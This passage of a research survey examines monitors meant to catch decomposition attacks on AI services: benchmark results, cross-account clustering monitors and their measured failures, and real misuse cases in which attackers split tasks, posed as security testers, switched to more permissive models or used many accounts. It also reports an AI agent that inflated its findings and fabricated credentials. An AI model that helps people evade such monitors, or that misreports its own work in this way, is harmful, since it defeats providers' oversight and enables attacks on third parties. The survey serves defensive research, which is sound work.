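For the middle two columns, the researchers picked the most favorable threshold that kept false positives at or below 10% on the test conversations, and the threshold could differ between the columns. The last column uses a threshold set on a separate sample of harmless conversations. This is more realistic because an operator has to choose a threshold before the attacks arrive.

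Reading the conversation raised recall from about 78% to about 95%, but it made the monitors flag attacks sooner. With the threshold set in advance, the monitor that judged the agent's current action raised its first flag early in 74.0% of attacks and late in 0.6%, and it missed 4.0%.

Part of the problem is how a timely flag is defined. The monitor that judges the overall purpose also scores the user's messages, so it often flags the request just before the agent acts on it, as with message 5 in the party example. That flag would prevent the booking, but it doesn't count as timely. When the researchers counted only scores on the agent's messages, this monitor's share of timely flags rose from 16.6% to 41.0% at the best threshold.

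The researchers also examined 21 flags from three monitors that came more than one message too early. Eighteen concerned preparation, such as writing a deceptive document that the agent had not yet sent. Two concerned steps that were already harmful, so the labels were too late. Only one flag had no reasonable basis.

These early flags are mostly successes for an operator that only wants to stop attacks, but they are more of a problem for one that must justify each block, because the transcript contains less evidence at that point and an honest user might have taken the same preparatory steps. The start of the window is also debatable. Claude Opus 5 labeled it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which independently labeled 40 of the transcripts, chose exactly the same message in 27.

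The monitor in the first row of the table caught 78.4% of the decomposition attacks, which is surprisingly high for a monitor that reads one message at a time. Many of the agent's individual steps must therefore look suspicious by themselves. Gemma 4 had access to the attacker's final goal when it wrote the agent's messages, which might have made the agent's intentions too obvious. To check, the researchers had it rewrite 50 attacks without the goal. A conversation-level monitor caught 40 of the rewritten attacks, compared with 42 of the originals, so access to the goal probably had little effect on that monitor's results. It seems more likely that some of the requests in DecomposedHarm are less innocent than the ones a careful attacker would choose.

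### Refusals and hidden instructions

An agent sometimes recognizes an attack and refuses to continue. To test how monitors respond, Pramod and colleagues copied harmful transcripts up to a certain point and added a refusal. In one set, the agent refused just before its first harmful action, so it did nothing wrong.

Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies with most models, at thresholds that flagged no more than 10% of ordinary harmless conversations. The monitor that judged the overall purpose flagged 82% to 99% of them with nearly every model. It usually gave the refusal itself a score above 8 out of 10. This monitor seems to treat a refusal that mentions apparent fraud as evidence that the conversation is about fraud.

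Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on its purpose. It uses reviewers' time without preventing harm, because the agent had already declined. But the user did make the requests, as the paper acknowledges, and an operator looking for malicious users might want to know about them. An operator could use one threshold for interrupting a conversation and another for reviewing it later.

The prompt injections exposed a bigger weakness in the monitor that judged the overall purpose. Every transcript in this test contained a malicious instruction, and the harmless ones were those in which the agent ignored it. This monitor scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, because the malicious text appeared in harmful and harmless transcripts alike. The monitor that judged the agent's current action scored 0.985. On decomposition attacks, judging the action instead of the purpose had lowered the score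 by less than 0.01. Judging the action in light of the conversation is therefore the better of the two designs for a service whose agents read email or web pages.

### From a benchmark to a live service

The sequential monitor did much better in the Oxford tests by Pramod and colleagues than in the tests by Shen and colleagues. Shen and colleagues' version, running on Qwen3-4B, caught 16.9% of the attacks in the TurnGate data while blocking 10.2% of harmless conversations. Pramod and colleagues' version caught 94.3% at a false positive rate of at most 10%. Both used similarly small models, so model size doesn't explain the difference.

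The versions had different inputs, since the one in the TurnGate tests read only the user's questions. The attacks also differed, because an agent that sends a fraudulent message leaves clearer evidence than a chatbot that answers a technical question. The harmless conversations probably matter a great deal too. In DecomposedHarm they are ordinary tasks with several steps, whereas Shen and colleagues chose ones that resemble attacks, which makes them closer to matched benign requests, the hardest cases for a real monitor. An operator whose customers include many chemists or security researchers should expect results closer to those of the TurnGate tests.

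The 10% limit on false positives that Pramod and colleagues use is also very generous when attacks are rare, and stricter limits may be impossible for some of these monitors. The researchers examined three of the main prompts with Gemma 4 on both decomposition attacks and prompt injections. In five of the six combinations, no threshold could keep false positives at or below 2% unless it was set so high that the monitor flagged nothing. Too many harmless conversations received the highest score, and a threshold can't separate conversations with the same score. A finer scale might help, but only if the model can tell those conversations apart.

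Most of the text in these tests is synthetic. Gemma 4 played both the agent and its tools in the Oxford benchmark, and an automated attacker produced the TurnGate conversations. Real users change the subject, make mistakes, and ask odd but legitimate questions, which may make their conversations harder for monitors to judge than synthetic ones. None of these benchmarks measured false positives on a service's real traffic.

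The recorded attacks also can't adapt. In a small experiment, Pramod and colleagues had a model reword parts of 40 recorded attacks of each type to get them past a monitor. It succeeded with at most five of them, but it could change only the wording, not what the agent did. The live attacker in the TurnGate tests could choose new questions after each block, so its 68% success rate after five rounds is a better guide to what a persistent opponent could achieve.

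All of these benchmarks put every piece of an attack in one conversation, where the monitor can read it. Sun and colleagues, whose theorems concern accounts that a service can't link, point out that the good results for the sequential monitor and TurnGate depend on this.

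## Simulated traffic: monitors that link requests across accounts

If each piece of an attack comes from a different account, neither a conversation-level monitor nor the per-user list that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested in 2025 can connect the pieces. Cross-account monitors are meant to connect them.

Outside researchers can't test cross-account monitors on a live service, so they insert staged attacks into large collections of harmless requests and replay the mixture as one stream. Two monitors published in the spring of 2026 caught most attacks in their designers' simulations. In another simulation that August, with strict limits on false blocks, adapted versions of both monitors stopped no attacks.

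### An attack spread over separate accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) first built an attack to test their monitor against. They gave a complete hacking exercise to a weaker open model, gpt-oss-120b, which passed parts of it to separate sessions of the stronger GPT-5.2, none of which received the full task.

On ten hard exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and up to 40% with GPT-5.2's help. The gain was this large because gpt-oss-120b was weak at these exercises. GLM-5 solved 90% of them alone, so GPT-5.2's help could add little.

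For comparison, the team had GPT-4.1 mini monitor one session at a time. It caught nearly every attack within a single conversation but only about 20% of the distributed ones. Distributed attacks could also complete more than twice as many steps before detection.

### How the monitor gathers weak signals

The new monitor handles each request in five steps.

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
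2. An embedding model turns the same text into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The system compares the vector with the center of each cluster of earlier requests, whichever accounts they came from. The request joins the closest cluster and shifts its center slightly. If no center is close enough, the request starts a new cluster.
4. Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious requests, without duplicates, and the system adds up the highest scores.
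5. If the total passes a threshold and enough of the requests are suspicious individually, a language model reads them together with the new request and decides whether to allow it. A new request also goes to this judge if it is suspicious on its own but not enough to refuse outright.

Suppose three employees, each using a separate account, ask the personnel assistant for overlapping salary averages. The ordinary monitor gives the questions scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, all too low for a refusal. The questions have similar meanings, so they fall into one cluster, and their scores add up to 1.3. If the threshold is 1.2, the judge reads all three questions and can detect that the combined answers would reveal somebody's salary.

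In the tests, the judge and the ordinary monitor were both GPT-4.1 mini, so any improvement came from reading related requests together, not from using a more capable model.

The clusters also keep the system fast. Comparing a new request with the cluster centers takes little time, whereas regrouping all earlier requests each time would take far too long. Only suspicious cases wait for the judge, and the added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

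### Results at two traffic mixes

Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks among harmless records of coding agents and web assistants. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, and they counted false positives per conversation, not per request.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
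| 10 | One session at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One session at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One session at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Linking accounts helped at both mixes, but the small number of attacks limits the evidence. With 50 attacks, the difference between 55% and 65.8% is about five attacks. The five runs used different samples of harmless traffic but the same attack tasks.

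Detection also got harder as the harmless traffic grew. With recall held near 85%, the false positive rate rose from about 3% to 4.30% in the larger mix. A real service presumably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each one that is part of an attack.

The cross-account monitor also caught attacks sooner. At the setting with 85.0% recall, its slowest detections (the 99th percentile) came after 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the ordinary monitor at a setting with 68.3% recall. Part of this gain reflects the higher recall, because the team counted a missed attack as lasting to its final step.

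The ordinary monitor, which was confined to single sessions, caught a surprisingly high 55% to 75% of attacks at low false positive rates. It should have caught very few if every piece had looked harmless. An attack sends many requests, and refusing just one counted as catching it. Still, some pieces must have looked suspicious by themselves, which gave the cross-account monitor signals to combine.

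### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six red-teamers, including some of the researchers, then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They could inspect its scores and clusters, and they made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs.

The exercise exposed two weaknesses. First, changes in vocabulary could scatter related requests over neighboring clusters, so any one cluster took longer to collect enough evidence for a review. The monitor now assigns each request to a set of related clusters. Second, ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false positives. To reduce these, the monitor now removes duplicates and gives the judge only the most suspicious entries.

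The monitor also turned out to catch ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to try variants of the same jailbreak from different accounts, and the variants fall into the same clusters. The monitor flagged 82% of the 644 sessions in which red-teamers tried to mislead the judge, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. Because the design kept changing during the exercise, these figures don't measure how well the final version works. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who puts great effort into disguising the pieces can still complete part of a task.

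### TwinGate and pieces that look unrelated

Overlapping salary questions resemble each other, but a request to book a hall has little in common with a request to write an invitation. An ordinary embedding model might put those two requests in different clusters even if both are for the same forbidden party. TwinGate, which Sun and colleagues published in April 2026, uses an embedding model trained to group such requests together. It uses only the text of the requests and no account data.

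During training, the model learns to give similar vectors to the original harmful request and all the pieces it was split into. Including the original request helps link pieces that have little to do with each other. The model also learns to keep the vectors of harmless requests away from those of harmful ones, but it doesn't learn to pull the harmless vectors together. When the team trained it to do that as well, performance collapsed.

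TwinGate also uses a second embedding model, without this training, to detect near-repetitions. If a new request is almost the same as an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it uses the trained model to find the closest earlier request and blocks the new one if the two are similar enough. The first piece of an attack normally gets through because there is no earlier piece to match it with.

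The team collected 8,681 harmful goals and about 250,000 harmless goals, split each goal into pieces, and added about 600,000 separate harmless requests. They set aside a tenth of the goals for the final test, in which TwinGate blocked at least one piece in more than 76% of the attacks while blocking under 0.2% of harmless requests. In a test with one version of each attack, the first block came on average at request 2.65, so the attacker had usually received one or two answers by then. Requiring two similar earlier requests before blocking, instead of one, lowered recall from 77% to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%.

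TwinGate is also fast, because its two models are much smaller than a typical language model used as a judge. On four graphics processors, it handled more than 1,700 requests a second. Memory is a tighter constraint. One processor could hold about six million earlier requests, which is 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests a second, and an attacker could wait longer than that between pieces. TwinGate therefore merges similar old requests. Detection remained nearly as good when it stored one entry for every four requests, but a day of traffic at the same rate would still require more than 21 million entries.

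An automated attacker succeeded 99% of the time without a defense and about 9% of the time against TwinGate. Rewording every piece raised the attacker's success rate to about 16%, and full access to TwinGate's trained model raised it to 18%. Further attempts helped little. TwinGate also stored failed attempts, which gave it more examples to match against later requests.

These are strong results, but the harmless requests in the test were easy. The team took them from public collections and discarded any that were labeled unsafe in the collections or flagged by Llama Guard, so few of the remaining requests are likely to involve the kind of help an attacker needs. If two honest users ask for related pieces of sensitive help, TwinGate may block the second for the same reason it would block an attacker. The 0.2% rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen.

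### A small test with misleading harmless cases

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduced CSTM-Bench, which has two sets of 54 scenarios. Each set contains 26 attacks, 14 ordinary harmless cases and 14 harmless cases designed to resemble attacks, such as a long series of routine approvals. For the second set, a language model reworded suspicious attack sessions so that each would look harmless on its own.

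Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the scenarios in three ways.

| What the model read | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, second set | Misleading harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| All sessions together | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

Giving the model the full record did not improve recall, even though the text easily fit in its context window. Selecting the most informative messages worked better, which supports showing a judge only a short list. But even the best method flagged three of the 14 misleading cases, and the sets are too small for precise comparisons. Scenarios also average only about 20 sessions, so the monitor did not have to find the related ones among millions.

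### Ten policies under two limits

In August 2026, Bowen Sun and colleagues tested monitors against matched benign requests, which their theorems identify as the main difficulty. Sun is also the first author of the TwinGate paper.

The researchers used the same 91 programming tasks and 11,393 matched benign requests as in their theoretical calculations. They started with 500 synthetic tasks and kept only those that met their definition of a decomposition attack and whose separately requested pieces worked when joined. Each piece is code with automatic tests. A benign request counted as a match only if its answer passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request. The researchers added 1.5 million ordinary requests as background, most of them from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

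The researchers compared ten policies, including one with no defense and one that knew exactly which piece each request would supply. They set any adjustable thresholds on a separate group of tasks, aiming to block at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of background requests.

The main test of whether the policies would work on new attacks used 23 additional tasks from 11 families that the developers had not used for training or setting thresholds. The table shows the results when the attacker got one attempt at each piece.

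| Policy | Attack success | Matched benign requests blocked | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Filter using word patterns | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Granite Guardian, a per-message guard model | 99.0% | 0.3% | Yes |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Request clusters with a judge | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Running summary with a judge | 2.5% | 64.7% | No |
| Judge with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 48.6% | 19.0% | No |
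| Judge reading neutral notes on each request | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Matching against a list of known pieces | 83.5% | 4.6% | No |
| Exact knowledge of every piece | 0% | 25.5% | No |

The request clusters follow the design by Brown and colleagues, and the running summary is adapted from the sequential monitor. Every policy within both limits let through at least 99% of the attacks. The four policies that stopped more attacks blocked too many honest requests.

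Some thresholds fitted the new tasks badly, so the researchers also chose the best ones in hindsight for the seven policies where this was possible, which excluded TwinGate and the clustering monitor. When these policies could block at most 1% of matched requests, the lowest attack success rate was 96.3%, and at 10% it was 60.3%. Stopping every attack required blocking 65.4% of matched requests, so badly chosen thresholds explain only a small part of the failure.

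A second set of simulations allowed retries. With about 11.6 matched benign requests per attacker request, every policy within the limits let through at least 99.4% of attacks on the first attempt and 100% after two. With only one matched benign request per attacker request, the policy with a running summary met both limits and held attack success to 39.8% on the first attempt, but success rose to 84.2% after five.

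The researchers also ran an easier version with more familiar tasks to check that the test could detect a working defense. In that version, matching against known pieces stopped every attack on the first attempt, but 98.9% got through after one retry.

### Why TwinGate blocked nothing

TwinGate failed partly because of how the researchers set it up for the new test. Their version read only the first 64 tokens of each request, typically less than 5% of the text. In the matched requests, more than half of those tokens belonged to a standard introduction. TwinGate was also trained on general harmful questions, and nobody retrained it on programming tasks.

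Sun and colleagues corrected the input and allowed up to 512 tokens. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the monitor then scored 0.78 at distinguishing the attackers' pieces from background traffic and 0.50 at distinguishing them from matched benign requests. Almost every request, honest or malicious, closely resembled an earlier one, so thresholds that met both limits blocked nothing. Settings that met only the limit on matched requests blocked 43% to 63% of background requests.

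The clustering monitor was also at a disadvantage because its judge had only two billion parameters and read only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched requests had longer introductions, so the judge usually didn't see the question. The researchers had planned to use a much larger judge but rejected it because of the cost. The result is therefore weak evidence about the original monitor, which used GPT-4.1 mini as its judge.

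The policy with exact knowledge provides much better evidence because it doesn't misclassify requests. When it kept one record for all users, it stopped every attack but blocked about a quarter of the matched benign requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no honest users, but an attacker who used a new account for every piece always succeeded. A better judge might correct the clustering monitor's classification errors, but its designers would still have to choose between shared records, separate records, or something in between.

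### What separates the good results from the bad

The three simulations differ in whom they treat as an honest user and in how many false blocks they permit.

| | Clustering monitor | TwinGate | Ten-policy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless traffic | Coding and web assistance | General requests screened for safety | Requests for the same pieces, plus ordinary traffic |
| False blocks | 1.47% to 4.30% of conversations | Under 0.2% of requests | Limits of 1% for matched and 0.5% for background requests |
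| Individual pieces | Some looked suspicious | Passed a safety check | A commercial model answered each one |

The clustering monitor's false positive rates all exceed the August limit for background traffic, although one is measured per conversation and the other per request. TwinGate's rate is well below that limit, but the April test did not measure how many matched benign requests TwinGate would block.

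The overall rate can be low even when there are many such blocks. In one of the August simulations, matched requests made up 0.061% of harmless traffic, so the policy with exact knowledge would block about 0.016% of all harmless requests. That is far less than TwinGate's 0.2%, even though the policy refused a quarter of the people who needed a sensitive piece. If matched requests made up 5% of harmless traffic, the same policy would block about 1.3% of all harmless requests.

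The choice of harmless traffic also helps explain why retries failed against TwinGate in April but succeeded in August. In the April test, few honest users wanted help similar to the attacker's, so TwinGate could block nearly anything that resembled an earlier attempt. Under a 1% limit on matched requests, a monitor has to let most such requests through, so rewording a blocked request may be enough to get it past the monitor.

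Fresh accounts are less directly useful to an attacker when the monitor doesn't use account data. TwinGate, for example, can match two pieces of an attack even if different accounts sent them. But a monitor that groups requests only by content may treat unrelated honest users as one attacker.

### How close the simulations are to real traffic

Attackers do spread their work over many accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites an Anthropic report of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that collected answers to train another model. Anthropic evidently found these accounts, so it is less clear how often a service can't connect such accounts.

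Khilar tested a monitor for this kind of campaign on real conversations from WildChat, treating each IP address as an account. The monitor looked for groups of accounts whose questions shifted together. On 17 weeks of traffic not used to design it, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But the campaign's 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of those monitored. When the share was 2.5% or less, no detector had both useful recall and an acceptable false alarm rate. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 accounts would be 0.05%.

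Honest users also coordinate, for example when students work on the same assignment or a company runs the same script from several accounts. When Khilar added harmless groups that were testing the model on a standard set of math problems, these groups triggered the monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as a real campaign. Real traffic therefore plausibly includes matched benign requests, although their share probably varies greatly between services. The campaigns sent about 1,640 questions a week, but a fragmentation attack may need only a handful, so it may be even harder to find.

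Evidence from outside the text could make the search much easier. When other data had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found 96% to 100% of the campaign's full set of accounts. That test gave the monitor the campaign's size and used thresholds chosen in hindsight, so a real service should expect to find a smaller share.

The rarity of attacks causes a further problem when a monitor compares requests in pairs. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) describes a method that scored 0.818 at telling whether two attack records belonged to the same campaign, where guessing would score 0.5. The 2,000 records formed 1,999,000 pairs, of which only 1,728 were true matches. Two of the 20 pairs that the method ranked highest were true matches, which is over 100 times better than chance, but an investigator would still waste time on the other 18.

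The August simulations also make assumptions that are harder to check, such as letting an attacker retry without penalty. A real service might suspend an account after a block or charge for a new one. Without an effective defense, an attack needed an average of only 3.45 accounts per task, even when the attacker used a new account for every request. The policy that blocked the most honest requests raised the average to 5.42. Needing so few accounts would deter attackers only if new accounts were expensive or slow to obtain.

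Incomplete monitoring can still make attacks take more work. Russinovich and colleagues argue that linking sessions forces attackers to maintain more identities, coordinate the pieces elsewhere and ask for less from each account. They want evaluators to state which requests a monitor can combine and to test monitors against attackers who move between accounts and providers. The simulations described here each cover a single service, so they do not measure what happens when an attacker sends some of the pieces to another service.

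## Records of real misuse

Real attackers use several services, and some split their work across sessions and accounts. The evidence comes mainly from AI companies' reports about users they banned and from logs that criminals left on their own computers. Neither source covers all attempts, so the records can show that fragmentation attacks happen but not how common they are or how often they succeed.

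### An espionage campaign in small tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organizations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

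The attackers had built a framework that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the wider purpose wasn't visible to the instances that carried them out. The framework tracked the attack, gathered results from many sessions and based new requests on them, so it reassembled the work outside any one conversation. Claude also did some of the dividing. In most of the laboratory attacks, a weaker model or a person did that. People approved the main steps, but Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

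Besides splitting the work into smaller requests, the attackers posed as employees of legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude's cooperation. Its report gives no refusal rates, so it is unclear how far the attackers would have got by splitting alone. They also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as login details that didn't work.

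According to Anthropic, the attack's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests and carried out several operations per second. Investigators spent the next ten days mapping its extent, banning accounts as they found them and notifying affected organizations. An attacker who needs only seven answers would produce far less activity, so the case is weak evidence that the same detection would work against a small fragmentation attack.

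Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared this group with other users whom Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse, 832 accounts in all. The group received the highest possible risk score, although it had used only 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each used. The researchers attribute the difference to how the group chained the techniques together. This supports the idea that a monitor has to consider how requests relate to each other. But the score also reflects an attack's observed or potential impact, which investigators may learn only afterward, so it doesn't show that a monitor could have identified the group in time.

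### From refusals to building blocks

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used a small number of ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious code, so the developer mostly asked for building blocks and probably assembled them elsewhere. The same code appeared in several conversations, so a monitor that compared conversations could have matched it. OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave the developer anything unavailable from public sources. If they didn't, the developer could have managed without ChatGPT, and the case falls outside Sun and colleagues' strict definition of a decomposition attack.

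Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Iranian operator used free accounts in 16 one-person organizations to build tools for spying on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the operator broke the work into ordinary-looking web development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. This case is the closest real-world counterpart to the laboratory comparisons of whole and split tasks, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split tasks.

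The same report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group split the work so that no single session revealed its full intent, which would have limited what a conversation-level monitor could detect. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

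Some operations consisted almost entirely of requests that any office might make. A procurement manager in Moscow asked Claude for supplier searches, price inquiries and tender documents to get around European trade controls on goods with military uses. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts in an influence operation that had ChatGPT extract usernames, remove links and format data for worksheets. A per-message monitor strict enough to block these requests would also block much legitimate clerical work.

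### Many accounts

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of Korean-language accounts, each apparently limited to one kind of technical work. One might handle only browser extensions and another only server settings. Each account would have looked like a specialist's to a monitor that checked accounts one at a time. But many of them were active in the same narrow time windows, which a cross-account monitor might use to link them. A team of programmers might also divide its work this way without trying to evade monitors.

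An attacker may use many accounts without splitting a task. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, and Anthropic says the purpose was to evade usage limits and detection. But the person asked for complete fabricated stories in each request, in batches of the same size and format. A filter could have detected the harm in one exchange, and the repetition would have helped connect the accounts.

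Stolen access keys make the links between messages misleading. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys stolen from other customers, which let the hacktivist's traffic blend in with theirs. In Sun and colleagues' terms, this put the attacker and an honest customer in one linkable group, so a monitor that judged the account as a whole would have judged them together.

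Well-funded organizations can get far more accounts than the handful that attackers needed in the August 2026 simulations. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba collected Claude's answers to train its own models, through over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The case shows that banning known accounts may delay a determined user only briefly, although Alibaba was not splitting a forbidden task into pieces.

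### Several models in one operation

In its 2025 report, OpenAI said it was increasingly disrupting groups that appeared to use more than one AI model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) makes the same point and adds that groups may use different models at different stages of an operation.

A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, where users believed they were talking to humans. At least 25,000 people talked with these personas over two weeks in April 2026. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for paid human workers, and a third model made profile images. According to Anthropic, the deception was not visible in any single exchange, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service. The studio seems to have chosen each model for what it does well, not to hide anything.

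Another case did involve evading refusals. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The developers had added a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude refused. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days and changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models first. Before this change, the refused requests still reached Anthropic, which is how investigators found the platform. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

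The Chinese AI company Zhipu also switched models after safeguards led it to give up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable. It moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these models expressly because they considered the safeguards weaker.

In most of these cases, the attacker replaced one model with another or gave each model a separate job. Both methods are simpler than the attacks Jones and colleagues tested. Replacing the model requires no reassembly, and better monitoring by the first provider can't prevent it.

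### How the companies found the operations

The companies banned the accounts in every case in the table.

| Operation | How the company found it | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking malware developer | Not stated | Shared technical indicators with industry |
| Korean-language accounts | Not stated | Shared technical indicators with partners |
| Iranian spying tools | Not stated | Updated safeguards and shared findings |
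| Yemeni weapons software | Internal investigation of suspected weapons work | Shared threat information |
| Dating apps | Not stated | Told other AI companies |
| Virology platform | Classifier blocked one request | Helped take down relay networks, told other AI companies and authorities |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Internal investigation | Built detection for the operation's habits |
| Kenyan political posts | Tip from OpenAI | Built detection for the operation's habits |

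In the Kenyan case, OpenAI noticed a banned user returning to its service, and its tip led Anthropic to an account mass-producing fake grassroots posts. Neither company needed to recognize pieces of a task to link the user to the account.

OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behavior instead of isolated interactions, because much harmful activity consists of requests that could be innocent. But neither company describes a monitor that recognized related pieces of any of these operations and joined them automatically. The virology case shows that a classifier that checks single messages or exchanges can still help against an operation split across requests, if one request is suspicious enough to start an investigation.

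The reports also give little information about how long the operations ran. The two weeks given for the dating apps are the period Anthropic examined, and the scheme may have run longer. Without start dates, nobody can calculate how many pieces an attacker obtained before detection.

### Logs from criminals' own computers

Programs such as Claude Code keep records on the user's computer. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (August 4, 2026) reports that Cisco's threat research group, Talos, collected records that hackers had accidentally exposed online. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes prompt histories, instruction files and the resulting tools.

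Talos lists splitting risky work across sessions and files as an effective way around models' safeguards. It found no sophisticated encoding, although ciphers had defeated small filters in laboratory tests. Users usually claimed to have permission, and falsely claiming to own the target system was "one of the most common" methods. Talos gives no counts, so we can't tell whether splitting was more or less common than lying.

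The clearest example of splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit that its operators used for several months to break into systems, mainly in Southeast Asia. It divided the work among more than a dozen specialized agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that a model refused, and it considers this division the toolkit's main way of evading safeguards. Specialized agents are also a common way to organize large software projects, but the operators reportedly worded the instructions neutrally as well, which suggests that they were trying to avoid refusals.

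Other users kept the whole project in one conversation. One of them, who had little programming knowledge, asked for a tool to flood servers with traffic, supposedly to test their own defenses. The model built it, then began to object as the conversation revealed more about the real targets. By then the user had the basic tool and appeared to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. A conversation-level monitor might have spotted the attack, but only if it had reacted before the model did.

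Refusals also led some users to change models. A Spanish-speaking hacker spent a long time trying to get one model to look for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram. The hacker then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. In at least one case, the resulting agent copied an app's database with records of more than 1,300 users. The provider of the first model could have seen the refused requests but not the theft.

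Skill limited what people achieved. Novices could get working tools but struggled to repair or improve them, while experts built what Talos calls a true force multiplier. This agrees with the laboratory finding that the weaker partner must be able to use the answers it receives. Counting the answers an attacker obtained would therefore overstate the uplift for many users.

VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that the research firm OpenAnalysis recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a compromised server. The attacker in this case also made tasks look like authorized security tests.

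### Who ends up in the record

A provider can report only on users it has detected, and Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. People who spread a few harmless-looking requests over accounts with nothing in common are the most likely to be missing, so a shortage of such cases in the reports is poor evidence that these attacks are rare. Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Guru and colleagues, who included only accounts with enough detail to classify, found that the share of banned users with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56% within a year. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

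The Talos logs have a different bias because they come from people who were careless with their files. No provider had to catch these people first, so the logs may include users whom providers never noticed. Researchers can also use the logs to trace a user from one company's model to another and see whether the finished tool worked, whereas OpenAI could only infer that the Russian-speaking developer had assembled the pieces. Providers have information that Talos lacks, such as links between accounts and the ordinary traffic needed to measure false positives, but these reports don't include false positive rates.

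The two kinds of source also disagree about how well safeguards work. OpenAI says its models consistently refused outright malicious requests, while Cisco's Talos says safeguards offered little protection. Both can be true, because a request that comes with a claim of permission is no longer outright malicious. Each has an interest in its version, since OpenAI is judging its own product and Cisco sells security.

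Even a complete log may leave the user's intent unclear. Talos found one project that followed the rules of a real bug bounty program and judged it legitimate. In other cases, Talos couldn't tell whether a client had authorized the work. An automated monitor with the same transcript would have the same problem and would have to decide while the user waited.

Splitting is similarly ambiguous, because programmers routinely break projects into parts and AI agents now do it for them. In another of Anthropic's cases, Chinese-speaking hackers had a lead agent divide the work among many others running in parallel, which also saves time. The evidence for evasion is stronger when splitting follows a refusal, as with the Russian-speaking developer, or when a group conceals its purpose in other ways, as the weapons developers in Yemen did. Most published cases don't include the order of requests and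 refusals, which outsiders would need to tell evasion from ordinary division of work.

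## Documents on identity checks, access limits and sharing between providers

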